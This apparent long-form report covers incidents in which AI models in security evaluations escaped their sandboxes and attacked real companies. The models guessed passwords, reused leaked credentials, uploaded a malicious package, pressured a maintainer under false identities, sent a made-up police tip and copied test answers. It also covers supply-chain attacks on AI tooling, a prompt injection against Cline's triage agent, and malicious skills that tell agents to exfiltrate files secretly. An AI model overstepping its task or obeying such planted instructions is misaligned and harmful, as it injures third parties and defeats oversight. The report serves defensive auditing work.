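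In the same week, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet because of an evaluator's misconfiguration and had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta published no full report and did not confirm a press claim that the model had also altered the company's internal systems.

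By then, journalists were asking Irregular whether the list was complete. A spokesperson called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues". But in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August that the company declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients and would not explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents.

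Irregular had at least one other client, Google, which confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during an Irregular test. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the break-ins. In one case, Gemini guessed a password at a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In the other two, it searched the web for the name, found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, and used them to enter those companies' systems.

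Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, and that Google confirmed them only weeks later, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities, but it decided not to publish the incidents because, it said, Gemini did no damage and disconnected once it identified the companies as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws.

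Irregular therefore already knew about Google's case when it told reporters in August that no issues were open. The statement may have been true of its settings, but it did not show how many intrusions there had been. A developer's public silence did not show that its tests had been free of intrusions either. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, but that had more to do with Google's decision not to publish than with its test results.

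| Developer | How it learned of the intrusions | When it made them public | What it is known to have examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, from 23 July | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | Relied on Irregular's investigation |
| Meta | Irregular says it notified all affected developers in late July | First week of August | No full report |
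| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after press questions | Press accounts give no number of runs |

Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Irregular notified every affected developer in late July. If this is right, no further developers should come forward with cases that Irregular knew of then. The statement doesn't cover cases Irregular had not yet found, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August.

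### One scenario or several?

Irregular and Anthropic describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular writes that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular also says that later disclosures by its customers concern the same underlying issue, and that it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

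The accounts may be compatible if the companies mean different things by "issue". If Irregular means that a fictional name clashed with a real domain, a single scenario could explain Anthropic's four runs with Opus 4.7, OpenAI's case and the password that Gemini guessed. Gemini's other two intrusions also began with a search for the name. Irregular mentions one instance like these, in which a model strayed to a site with a similar name and found credentials there.

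However, a shared name cannot explain the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. Like the other incidents, these two involved an open connection to the internet. Irregular attributes "most of the issues" it found to controls on internet access, which suggests that it found more than one issue. Describing the failure as an open connection is more useful to an auditor, because it leads to a search of every environment that could have been open, regardless of the test's scenario or the target's name.

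No one disputes that Irregular supplied the environments in all the cases from these four developers, or that models in those environments could reach the internet when they were not supposed to. Irregular says it has fixed the fault. It has not said how many environments were open, when each one became open, or how many customers' runs took place in them. The January incident shows only that the problem had existed for about half a year before anyone found it.

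Without those details, another customer of Irregular's can't tell whether its own tests were affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October, suggests asking any testing company whether it could identify the affected runs if it discovered a faulty configuration three months after a test. To do so, the company would need a record of the configuration behind every run. It could then trace the affected runs much faster than by searching millions of transcripts.

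Irregular described its audit as still in progress and promised to share any further findings. It also announced a white paper on running such tests safely. Neither seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it mistook the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

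By September, Anthropic still believed that properly sealed environments would have prevented the incidents, but it now also saw two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

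Mythos 5's run was the most worrying. Anthropic took the results the model had received during the attack and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

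Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it made the internet look more real just before the model committed to the PyPI attack, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. The replays used simulated responses and began partway through an attack, so the percentages may be different in a complete run.

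The research model stopped its attack in the original run but went on attacking in most replays, and Anthropic now thinks its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Irregular disagrees. It says the models mainly believed they were in a simulation, and that the attacks on the real domain reveal nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, since most leading models can now exploit such a badly protected site. That is a good argument about the models' abilities, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued after acknowledging that the target might be real.

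The revised explanation widens what the nuclear regulator calls the extent of cause. If the models' behaviour contributed, the same failure could happen wherever a model meets an obstacle and has a way around it, including where it is allowed to use the internet.

Anthropic therefore searched its training runs for similar behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Most of these episodes came from a group of tasks in which the model operated websites and applications, and in some of these tasks a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on. Anthropic found no single root cause, but concluded that it had been wrong to leave out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot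 succeed.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

In the same weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident that looks much like the ones at Irregular. Its agents were also working on capture-the-flag exercises without the usual filters, and they acted against real people and services. But AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

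According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, and in one it used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

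AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It did not explain how the agents could use the internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the failure. AISI intended the agents to have internet access but did not adequately limit what they did with it, whereas at Irregular the connection was open when it should have been closed.

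The first stage of Anthropic's method would help an auditor very little at AISI. All 122 runs had internet access, so signs of access could not separate the 10 bad runs from the rest. The auditor would have to compare each action with what the task allowed. AISI noticed the problem when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

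The remedy also differed, since Irregular could close the connection but AISI wanted to keep some access so that its tests stayed realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them.

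ComplexDiscovery reports another similar result with a different cause. The security firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had copied the answers to a test from GitHub. Most of the web was blocked, but a list of permitted sites intended for software packages also included GitHub, so the model reached the answers without escaping the test environment. The environment's settings were working as written, so a check for departures from the intended settings would have found nothing wrong.

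In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic suspected that its models showed the same recklessness and biased reasoning in the incidents at AISI and at Irregular. A search for open connections would therefore group these incidents differently from a search for models that overstep their task, and neither search can replace the other.

A later case at Anthropic shows why searching for unexpected access is not enough. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a made-up tip. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police filter treated the tip as spam and that it never reached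 a detective. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened and some weeks after announcing the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Because Claude was supposed to be on the web, a web address in that transcript would have looked normal.

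## How does an organisation find which agents depend on a compromised component?

Exposure tracing starts from a component known to be bad, such as a release that someone has tampered with, and finds whatever depends on it, whereas a search of transcripts starts from what agents did.

### Five steps

An auditor can work through the following steps in order, going back to earlier ones as new facts come in.

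1. Fix the affected versions and the time window. Early announcements are often wrong about both, so it is safer to begin with the widest range that any credible account supports.
2. List the components. The auditor looks for every copy of the bad versions on servers, laptops and build machines, and inside other packages that install the component for their own use. A package proxy needs its own check, because it may keep serving a stored copy after the public registry has deleted the original.
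3. Link each copy to the agents that used it during the window. An agent that ran for ten minutes in a temporary sandbox counts, even if the sandbox no longer exists.
4. Add credentials, network exits and update channels. A credential links the component that holds it to whatever it unlocks. A network exit is any route by which a component can send data out. An update channel is the route by which new versions arrive, including the people and machines that can publish them.
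5. Follow the links. The auditor adds everything that the bad component could influence, then everything that those things could influence, and stops when a round adds nothing new.

The result shows what an attacker could have reached. To learn what the attacker did reach, the auditor needs logs.

### What a bill of materials records

A good bill of materials makes the second step much faster. Hao and Tan (2026) explain in *MCP Pitfall Lab* that bills of materials for AI cover models, datasets, prompts and model settings as well as ordinary software. A program can compare such a list with published warnings. For example, OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, has a machine-readable entry for the LiteLLM attack described below that gives the package's name and the two affected version numbers.

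Such a list leaves out much of what connects an agent to a component. A changed tool description can redirect an agent while the software version stays the same. In Hao and Tan's tests, attacks through tampered tool descriptions or input definitions succeeded in 22.6% of runs. The list may also omit instruction files that an agent fetches later, such as a skill, even if it includes the firm's own prompts.

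The list also omits permissions. In the expenses office, it would show that the firm has a payment tool server, but not which agents may call it or how much money its token can move. A service that a supplier runs on its own machines may not appear, because the customer never installs a package.

Hao and Tan propose a *Semantic MCP-BOM*, a bill of materials that also describes what a tool server lets an agent do. It records each tool's description and the inputs it accepts, and labels risky inputs such as recipients and web addresses. It also records whether a tool supplies private data or performs a sensitive action, which checks the server applies, and whether the server logs risky calls. The office's auditor could search these records for every tool server that lets an agent name any payee.

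To test the idea, Hao and Tan defined six common mistakes in building tool servers and used a program to check these records for four of them. The program scored 0.727 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of real mistakes it found. The other two mistakes involve data passing from one tool to another, or from an image into a tool call. Each tool can look harmless on the list, so an auditor needs the record of an actual run to find these mistakes. The tests used three staged workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, and the program may perform differently on servers from real suppliers.

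These records describe what a tool server offers to agents. The auditor still has to add which credentials the server holds and who can publish its next version.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm runs five agents. Agents A, B and C send their requests through model gateway G. Agents C and D use tool server T. G and T both fetch software packages through package proxy P and log in to it with the same credential. Agent E uses none of these.

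As in the graph of the expenses office, an arrow means that whoever controls the first item can influence the second. The firm's arrows are:

- P → G and P → T, because G and T install what P supplies
- G → A, G → B and G → C
- T → C and T → D

The firm learns that its version of G is malicious. Its software list shows where G runs and that A, B and C use it, so the firm checks those three agents. But the list does not show what the shared credential can do. If the credential can upload packages as well as fetch them, as OpenAI's "reader" credential for Artifactory could, an intruder in G can plant a package in P. This adds the arrow G → P.

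The auditor follows the arrows outward from G. The first round adds A, B, C and P, the second adds T, and the third adds D. The intruder could therefore reach four agents, including D, which has never used the gateway. No arrow leads to E. Starting from P gives the same four agents, whether or not the credential can upload.

To protect D, the firm needs a cut set, which is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from a given starting point to a given target. Only one path leads from G to D (G → P → T → D), so the smallest cut set contains one arrow, which can be any of the three on that path.

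| Arrow to remove | What the firm would do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| G → P | Make the credential read-only | Nothing, if G and T only ever fetch packages |
| P → T | Stop T from fetching packages | Updates to T |
| T → D | Disconnect D from T | D's tools |

Making the credential read-only is the smallest change in practice. Giving G and T separate credentials would not break the path if G's could still upload, but it would let the firm revoke G's during an incident without cutting off T.

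A malicious package that is already in P is harder to contain. It can reach agents through P → G → A and through P → T → D. These paths have no arrow in common, so the firm has to stop both G and T from fetching from P. It also has to check what G and T installed earlier, because blocking new fetches doesn't remove a package they already have.

If the intruder copied the shared credential while in G and can connect to P from elsewhere, the graph also gains an arrow from the intruder directly to P. Deleting G doesn't remove that arrow. The firm has to revoke the credential.

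### The LiteLLM gateway, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which programs can use many companies' language models. On 24 March, someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, with code that collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites 95 million downloads of LiteLLM in the month before the attack.

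The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems, which LiteLLM ran in the system that builds its releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes that attackers who had compromised Trivy used stolen credentials to get into its publishing process. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure* identifies the stolen credential as a long-lived PyPI publishing token. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about the apparent link to Trivy on the day of the attack, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*.

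Trivy ran before release and was not part of the package that users installed, so the package's bill of materials would normally omit it. A firm that searched its own systems for Trivy and found nothing could still have installed a malicious copy of LiteLLM. To see the connection, the firm's auditor would have needed a record of LiteLLM's update channel, including every tool that could read the publishing token.

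Reading LiteLLM's source code would not have helped either, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing the source repository. LiteLLM later audited its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by comparing the published files with the source code, and found them clean.

Users could not tell whether they were exposed just from knowing whether they had chosen to use LiteLLM. Some projects never chose it but got it through an agent framework or an MCP server that installs it automatically. If the framework accepted the newest version, it could have installed a malicious one. But people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the whole gateway, were safe because the image specified exact package versions.

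It is also unclear how long the packages could be downloaded. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) repeats the company's figure of about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked further downloads by quarantining them. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the quarantine more than two hours later.

| Source | Window on 24 March (UTC) |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's summary | 10:39 to about 11:19 |
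| LiteLLM's advice on who may be affected | 10:39 to 16:00 |
| Search scripts on LiteLLM's page | 08:00 to 12:44 |
| Integrity360 | Quarantine at 13:38 |

The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the time of discovery. Integrity360 says that the research company FutureSearch noticed the attack at 11:48, when the malware crashed one of its machines. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) claims that the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI. If both accounts are right, PyPI could not have acted on that report by 11:19. An auditor would do best to use the period ending at 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages.

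LiteLLM's report gives no number of affected users. At the previous month's average rate, people and automatic builds would have downloaded LiteLLM about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, or about 394,000 times by 13:38. Presumably fewer downloads were malicious, because many builds ask for an exact older version, but the estimate depends heavily on the period used.

Users could find out whether they had installed a bad version by checking the version number, looking for a file that version 1.82.8 left behind, and searching network logs for connections to the attackers' web addresses. The version number shows only what is installed now, so it doesn't help with a build machine that has since been updated or no longer exists. For those cases, LiteLLM published two scripts from a volunteer that search old build logs for the bad versions.

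Those scripts can miss affected builds. Their window would leave out builds between 12:44 and the later quarantine time. If a log no longer exists or the script lacks permission to read it, the script treats the build as having no match. The search pattern finds the version number written with a hyphen but not with a double equals sign, as in "litellm==1.82.7". "No matches found" therefore does not show that every build was clean. An auditor should count the unreadable logs separately and report them as unchecked.

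Uninstalling LiteLLM removed the malicious code, but stolen keys still worked. The LiteLLM team told anyone who had installed or run a bad version to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and replace it, including cloud keys, database passwords and tokens for controlling server clusters. For each credential, the auditor has to start a new trace from whatever it gives access to. The team also had to replace its own maintainers' credentials, and it stopped new releases until it had rebuilt its release system, which produced version 1.83.0 by 30 March.

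### The Cline coding agent, February 2026

Five weeks earlier, attackers had used a stolen publishing token against Cline, an AI coding agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages, at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent that was not malicious.

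According to the maintainers' advisory, which the security firm Miggo reproduces, Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. One machine can download a package several times, so fewer than 4,000 machines may have installed the bad version.

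Other early counts have been far too low. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for code editors. Microsoft initially put the number of installations at 28, but StepSecurity (2026) later reported that the chief executive of Nx thought it might exceed 6,000. An organisation that relies on a first count to decide whether to search its own machines could easily decide wrongly.

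Cline's users had to check for OpenClaw as well as for the compromised version of Cline. OSV (2026) lists the maintainers' instructions, which told users to update Cline and then remove OpenClaw if they had not meant to install it. A user who had only updated Cline would see a clean version number while OpenClaw remained on the machine. The attack had added an agent that no earlier inventory listed, so the auditor would have to give it its own node in the graph, along with the files and accounts it could use.

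The token's history explains why Cline was still vulnerable after it removed the original flaw. Cline had used an AI agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. Khan's *Clinejection* describes how an outsider could use a report to manipulate this agent and, from there, steal the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly test versions. Khan says the flaw existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

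The nightly credentials had the same access as the full-release credentials because of how the registries handled permissions. An auditor who relied on the word "nightly" would have linked the sorting agent only to test versions and missed its path to every Cline user.

Cline removed the flawed sorting agent but did not revoke the npm token, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. The malicious release came eight days after Khan's window ended. Cline then revoked the token and changed its publishing system so that GitHub's build service proves its identity for each release. This system needs no long-lived token that an intruder could steal and reuse.

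Cline reported that the attackers had not accessed users' data. Most users probably only needed to remove OpenClaw and update Cline. But Cline had to trace everything the sorting agent could have reached while the flaw was open, including credentials for two extension marketplaces.

### The Claude Code extension, October 2026

Cursor makes a code editor and runs a marketplace of extensions for it. On 29 October, the marketplace supplied tampered copies of Anthropic's extension for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the attack lasted from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. The malicious code tried to set up lasting remote access to each machine and sent the attackers details about the machine.

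Cursor's first notice listed one bad version, 2.1.313, with a fingerprint for the Mac package and another for the Windows package. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, which lets an auditor recognise the same file elsewhere. Cursor corrected the notice the next morning. The Japanese edition of the corrected notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists version 2.1.312. It assigns the original Windows fingerprint to 2.1.312 and omits the original Mac fingerprint.

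An organisation that searched only for version 2.1.313 on the first day would have missed every machine with 2.1.312. According to the corrected list, the original fingerprints would not have found 2.1.313 on either kind of machine. Searching for what the malicious code left behind would have worked better, because both versions tried to add the same key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine. Cursor gave users a command to check for that key. Anyone who had saved the first day's results still needed to repeat the version and fingerprint searches with the new list.

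Early reports also disagreed with Cursor's later findings about where the copies came from. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) named Open VSX, a public marketplace that serves several editors, as the source. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that Phorion, the security firm that found the malicious extension, did the same. If they had been right, users of other editors such as Windsurf could have been exposed too.

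Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that Cursor later established that the attackers had put the copies directly on the cache that serves its own marketplace. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* says the attack did not compromise Open VSX or Anthropic's original extension. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft had no evidence of malicious packages on its marketplace or on npm. An auditor who downloaded the extension from Open VSX to inspect it could have found a clean copy while Cursor's users had a malicious one, so the trace has to record each copy's source as well as its name and version.

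Uninstalling the extension could leave the attackers' scripts running, because the malicious code had installed them separately. Cursor provided programs to remove the scripts and advised users to consider rebuilding affected machines. The attackers could not have logged in to most machines, because turning on remote access required administrator rights that the extension lacked. The code collected only the names of stored credentials, not their values. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials, because an attacker who did log in could have read the values later.

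### A key in a supplier's hands

The attack on Cursor's marketplace had started with another company. On 13 November, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) records, Cursor published a report that traced it to Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models for other businesses. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out the path:

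1. Attackers obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data that the two companies shared.
2. The data included old records of coding agents' sessions, and some of these contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials, the attackers entered online services that Cursor used and found further information there, including credentials that users had sent to customer support.
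4. They used a stolen internal credential to put the tampered extensions on the marketplace's cache.

Read-only access can be dangerous when the data contains credentials. Fireworks had this kind of access to the storage, and an auditor might have left the link out of the graph because Fireworks could not change anything at Cursor. The session records contained credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, so a small sample of the records would probably have included none. The transcripts that developers keep for retrospective review carry the same risk, because they can contain any password or key that the agent saw while it worked.

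Cursor had noticed unusual activity, revoked the key it had given Fireworks and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. By then, TecnoAndroid reports, the attackers held another credential that could publish extensions. Revoking the Fireworks key blocked their original access but did not disable this second credential. Cursor dates the last malicious activity to 1 November, three days after it withdrew the extension.

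Two other companies traced incidents to Fireworks, which had discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that attackers used the supplier's valid credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. The software company Notion said the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant.

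A bill of materials for Uber's or Cursor's own software would not have listed the credentials each had given Fireworks. David recommends limiting each credential to the data the supplier needs and the networks it should connect from. A customer must also be able to cut a supplier off quickly. Cursor did this by deactivating the key and moving its model traffic away from Fireworks. It could move the traffic because it had somewhere else to send it.

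## How are other components searched for a similar flaw, and how well does the search work?

In a variant search, an auditor checks other components for the mistake that caused a known flaw. The more generally the auditor describes that mistake, the more there is to check and the more false alarms the search produces.

### One flaw, three descriptions

In the expenses office, the mail tool server opens any file an agent names. Suppose the firm now has 12 tool servers, and an outsider's email has led an agent to read the payroll through the mail server. The auditor could describe the flaw in three ways:

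1. The attachment tool in version 2.3 of the mail server opens files outside its folder.
2. A tool passes a file name from an agent to the file system without checking the folder. Security engineers call this error path traversal.
3. The firm assumed that agents only send tools values that its own staff intended.

The table shows what might follow from each. The numbers are invented.

| Description | What the auditor searches | Alerts | Real flaws | False alarms |
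|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty tool | Every machine, for version 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A class of coding error | All code in the 12 tool servers that opens files | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| A false assumption | Every value an agent can send to a tool, and the skills that tell agents what to send | 150 | 9 | 141 |

The first search finds the mail server and a forgotten copy of it on a test machine. It misses the ledger server, which is a different program with the same flaw. The second search finds the ledger server and two others, but it also flags code that is safe because the file name never changes or another part of the program checks it. The third search also finds that the payment server accepts any bank account number an agent supplies. The second search could not find this because no file is involved.

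The second description produces 18 more alerts than the first and reveals three more flaws, or six extra alerts per extra flaw. The third produces 130 more alerts than the second and reveals four more flaws, or about 33 per flaw. At 20 minutes per alert, checking takes 40 minutes for the first description, nearly seven hours for the second and 50 hours for the third. The last search may still be worthwhile, since the payment flaw could cost the firm more than all the others together. An auditor can start with the narrow description, which gives quick and reliable answers, and then widen it.

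OpenAI similarly widened its response to the attacks on its package proxy, from single functions to every service a sandbox can reach.

Describing a flaw broadly makes particular sense when it lies in how agents and tools communicate. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that MCP standardises this communication, so an attack that works on one implementation may work on many others. Their survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

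Auditors have four main methods for searching, and each suits different flaws.

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known versions and indicators | Flaws and malicious files that someone has already reported | New flaws and rewritten copies of old ones |
| Static code analysis | Coding errors, in the programming languages it supports | Harmful instructions in ordinary text |
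| Review of instructions by a language model | Hidden orders, excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour | Malware in bundled files |
| Execution in a sandbox | Harmful behaviour during the test, however the component is written | Behaviour that the test doesn't trigger, and components that won't start |

### Matching known versions and indicators

This method takes the least effort of the four, and auditors could use it to find bad copies of LiteLLM and the Claude Code extension. It works only for problems that someone has already recorded, and the records for MCP are still sparse.

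*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 public vulnerability records and kept 24 as real MCP flaws, because the abbreviation "MCP" has other meanings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a similar search of the US government's National Vulnerability Database that returned 116 entries, 35 of which concerned open-source tool servers. Both counts date from February 2026. The count of 24 is lower even though it also covers MCP client programs and the libraries developers build on, so the two teams must have used different criteria or different records.

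The second team also searched the security notices and problem reports of 100 MCP projects on GitHub and found 18 flaws that had not come up in its database search, bringing its total to 53 flaws in 45 servers. An auditor who checked only the database would have missed about a third of the flaws the team found in public sources.

Most of the 24 flaws in the first collection belong to a few familiar classes, such as path traversal and command injection, in which text from outside becomes part of a command that the computer runs. The same classes appear in servers, clients and shared libraries, so auditors who find one flaw have good reason to search all three kinds of component for others of the same class.

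### Flaws that spread by copying

When developers copy code, they copy its flaws, and a program that compares files can find the copies quickly. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, in March 2026. They found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills. When they checked 100 of these groups by hand, 97 contained real duplicates, and about a fifth of the copying was between different authors.

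One skill for booking business travel appeared in the registry in four near-identical copies. Its code inserts unchecked text from an agent into system commands in nine places. An auditor who reported only the first copy would have left the same flaw in the other three.

Copying can also make a problem look more widespread among authors than it is if an audit reports only the total. Li and colleagues found 1,350 places where a skill required an exact version of a Python package with a known flaw, but 1,092 of these came from one author, who had copied the same 127-line package list into 40 skills.

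Attackers use templates too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills in two other registries. A single publisher was behind 85 of them, which impersonated different brands but all contained the same 26 lines of text. Searching for those lines would have found all 85 with very little effort, but probably none of the other 72.

An auditor who finds a near-duplicate also has to look at the differences, because similarity alone doesn't show that two skills are equally safe or dangerous. Liu and colleagues also found a malicious copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The copy was 98.3% identical to the original, but the attacker had added three lines, which got the agent to run a script that uploaded the user's files.

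### Static analysis of code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The simplest kind looks for suspicious words or functions. A more precise kind, taint analysis, checks whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. Li and colleagues define it with three sets:

- *S*, the sources, where untrusted data enters
- *K*, the sinks, which are the dangerous operations
- *N*, the sanitizers, which are checks that make the data safe

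The analysis reports a flaw if data can flow from some source in *S* to some sink in *K* without passing through a sanitizer in *N*. In the office, the source is the file name an agent supplies, the sink is the function that opens the file, and the sanitizer would be a check on the folder. A more general description of the flaw uses larger sets. For example, if the auditor adds web requests, system commands and payments to *K*, the same analysis finds more kinds of flaw but raises more false alarms.

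Li and colleagues looked for skills in which an agent's input could reach a system command or run as code. Their analysis flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed 315 of them, or 37%. The analysis was simply wrong in 388 of the rejected cases, and in another 111 the data came from a source that an agent doesn't control. Two reviewers labelled all 848 cases independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.645, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly disagreed about whether a setting came from the agent or from the person running it.

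The analysis also missed some flaws. Its first step skipped two kinds of JavaScript file, and when Li and colleagues included them, they confirmed 32 more flawed skills. It did not cover shell scripts, which 14% of the skills contain, and a partial check of those confirmed another eight. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes an analysis of tool servers that covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages used by nearly 80% of the servers its team collected. An auditor who uses such a tool should list the components in other languages as unchecked.

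Static analysis works better when a second step tries to trigger the flaws it finds. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that does this for tool servers. It first locates a suspicious data flow and the tool that contains it. Then it gives an agent ordinary-language requests, revising them until the agent triggers the flaw in a running copy of the server or the attempt fails. The second step matters because an agent may pick a different tool or rewrite a value that looks malicious.

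Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source projects and found 106 previously unknown flaws, all of which they confirmed with working attacks. Sixty-seven have received public record numbers so far. In a comparison with two existing scanners, their tool raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of flaws. The other two had false-positive rates ranging from 24.6% to 43.1% and missed between 63.8% and 73.1% of the flaws. The tool reports only flaws it has exploited, so the absence of false alarms is expected. The miss rate can be measured only on flaws that were already known, so it may be higher across the 39,884 projects.

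The search was also limited to three classes of error: command injection, path traversal and requests to addresses chosen by an attacker. It left out login systems, faulty settings and tools designed to run any command. An auditor tracing compromise paths should still list such tools, since an attacker who can influence the agent may not need a coding error to misuse them.

### Reading instructions

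Liu and colleagues counted 632 harmful elements in their 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% in the written instructions and 8.5% in executable code. One email skill told agents to send a hidden copy of every message to an attacker and not to mention it to the user. Tool descriptions can also contain harmful instructions. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, cites a tool that appeared to offer a daily fact but made agents send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker.

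Searching for particular phrases finds some of these instructions, but security advice often contains the same phrases as an attack. Li and colleagues used 12 patterns to look for risky installation steps, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. One pattern, for commands that expose secrets, produced 2,232 of the 3,440 matches in skills' main instruction files, and most of these were warnings or placeholders. Matches for download-and-run commands were more reliable under an installation heading, where 95% were real instructions, compared with 48% elsewhere in the file.

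The main instruction files still needed checking. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 skills had a real risky instruction in those files, and only about 40 had one in an installer script, which is where a conventional package scanner would focus.

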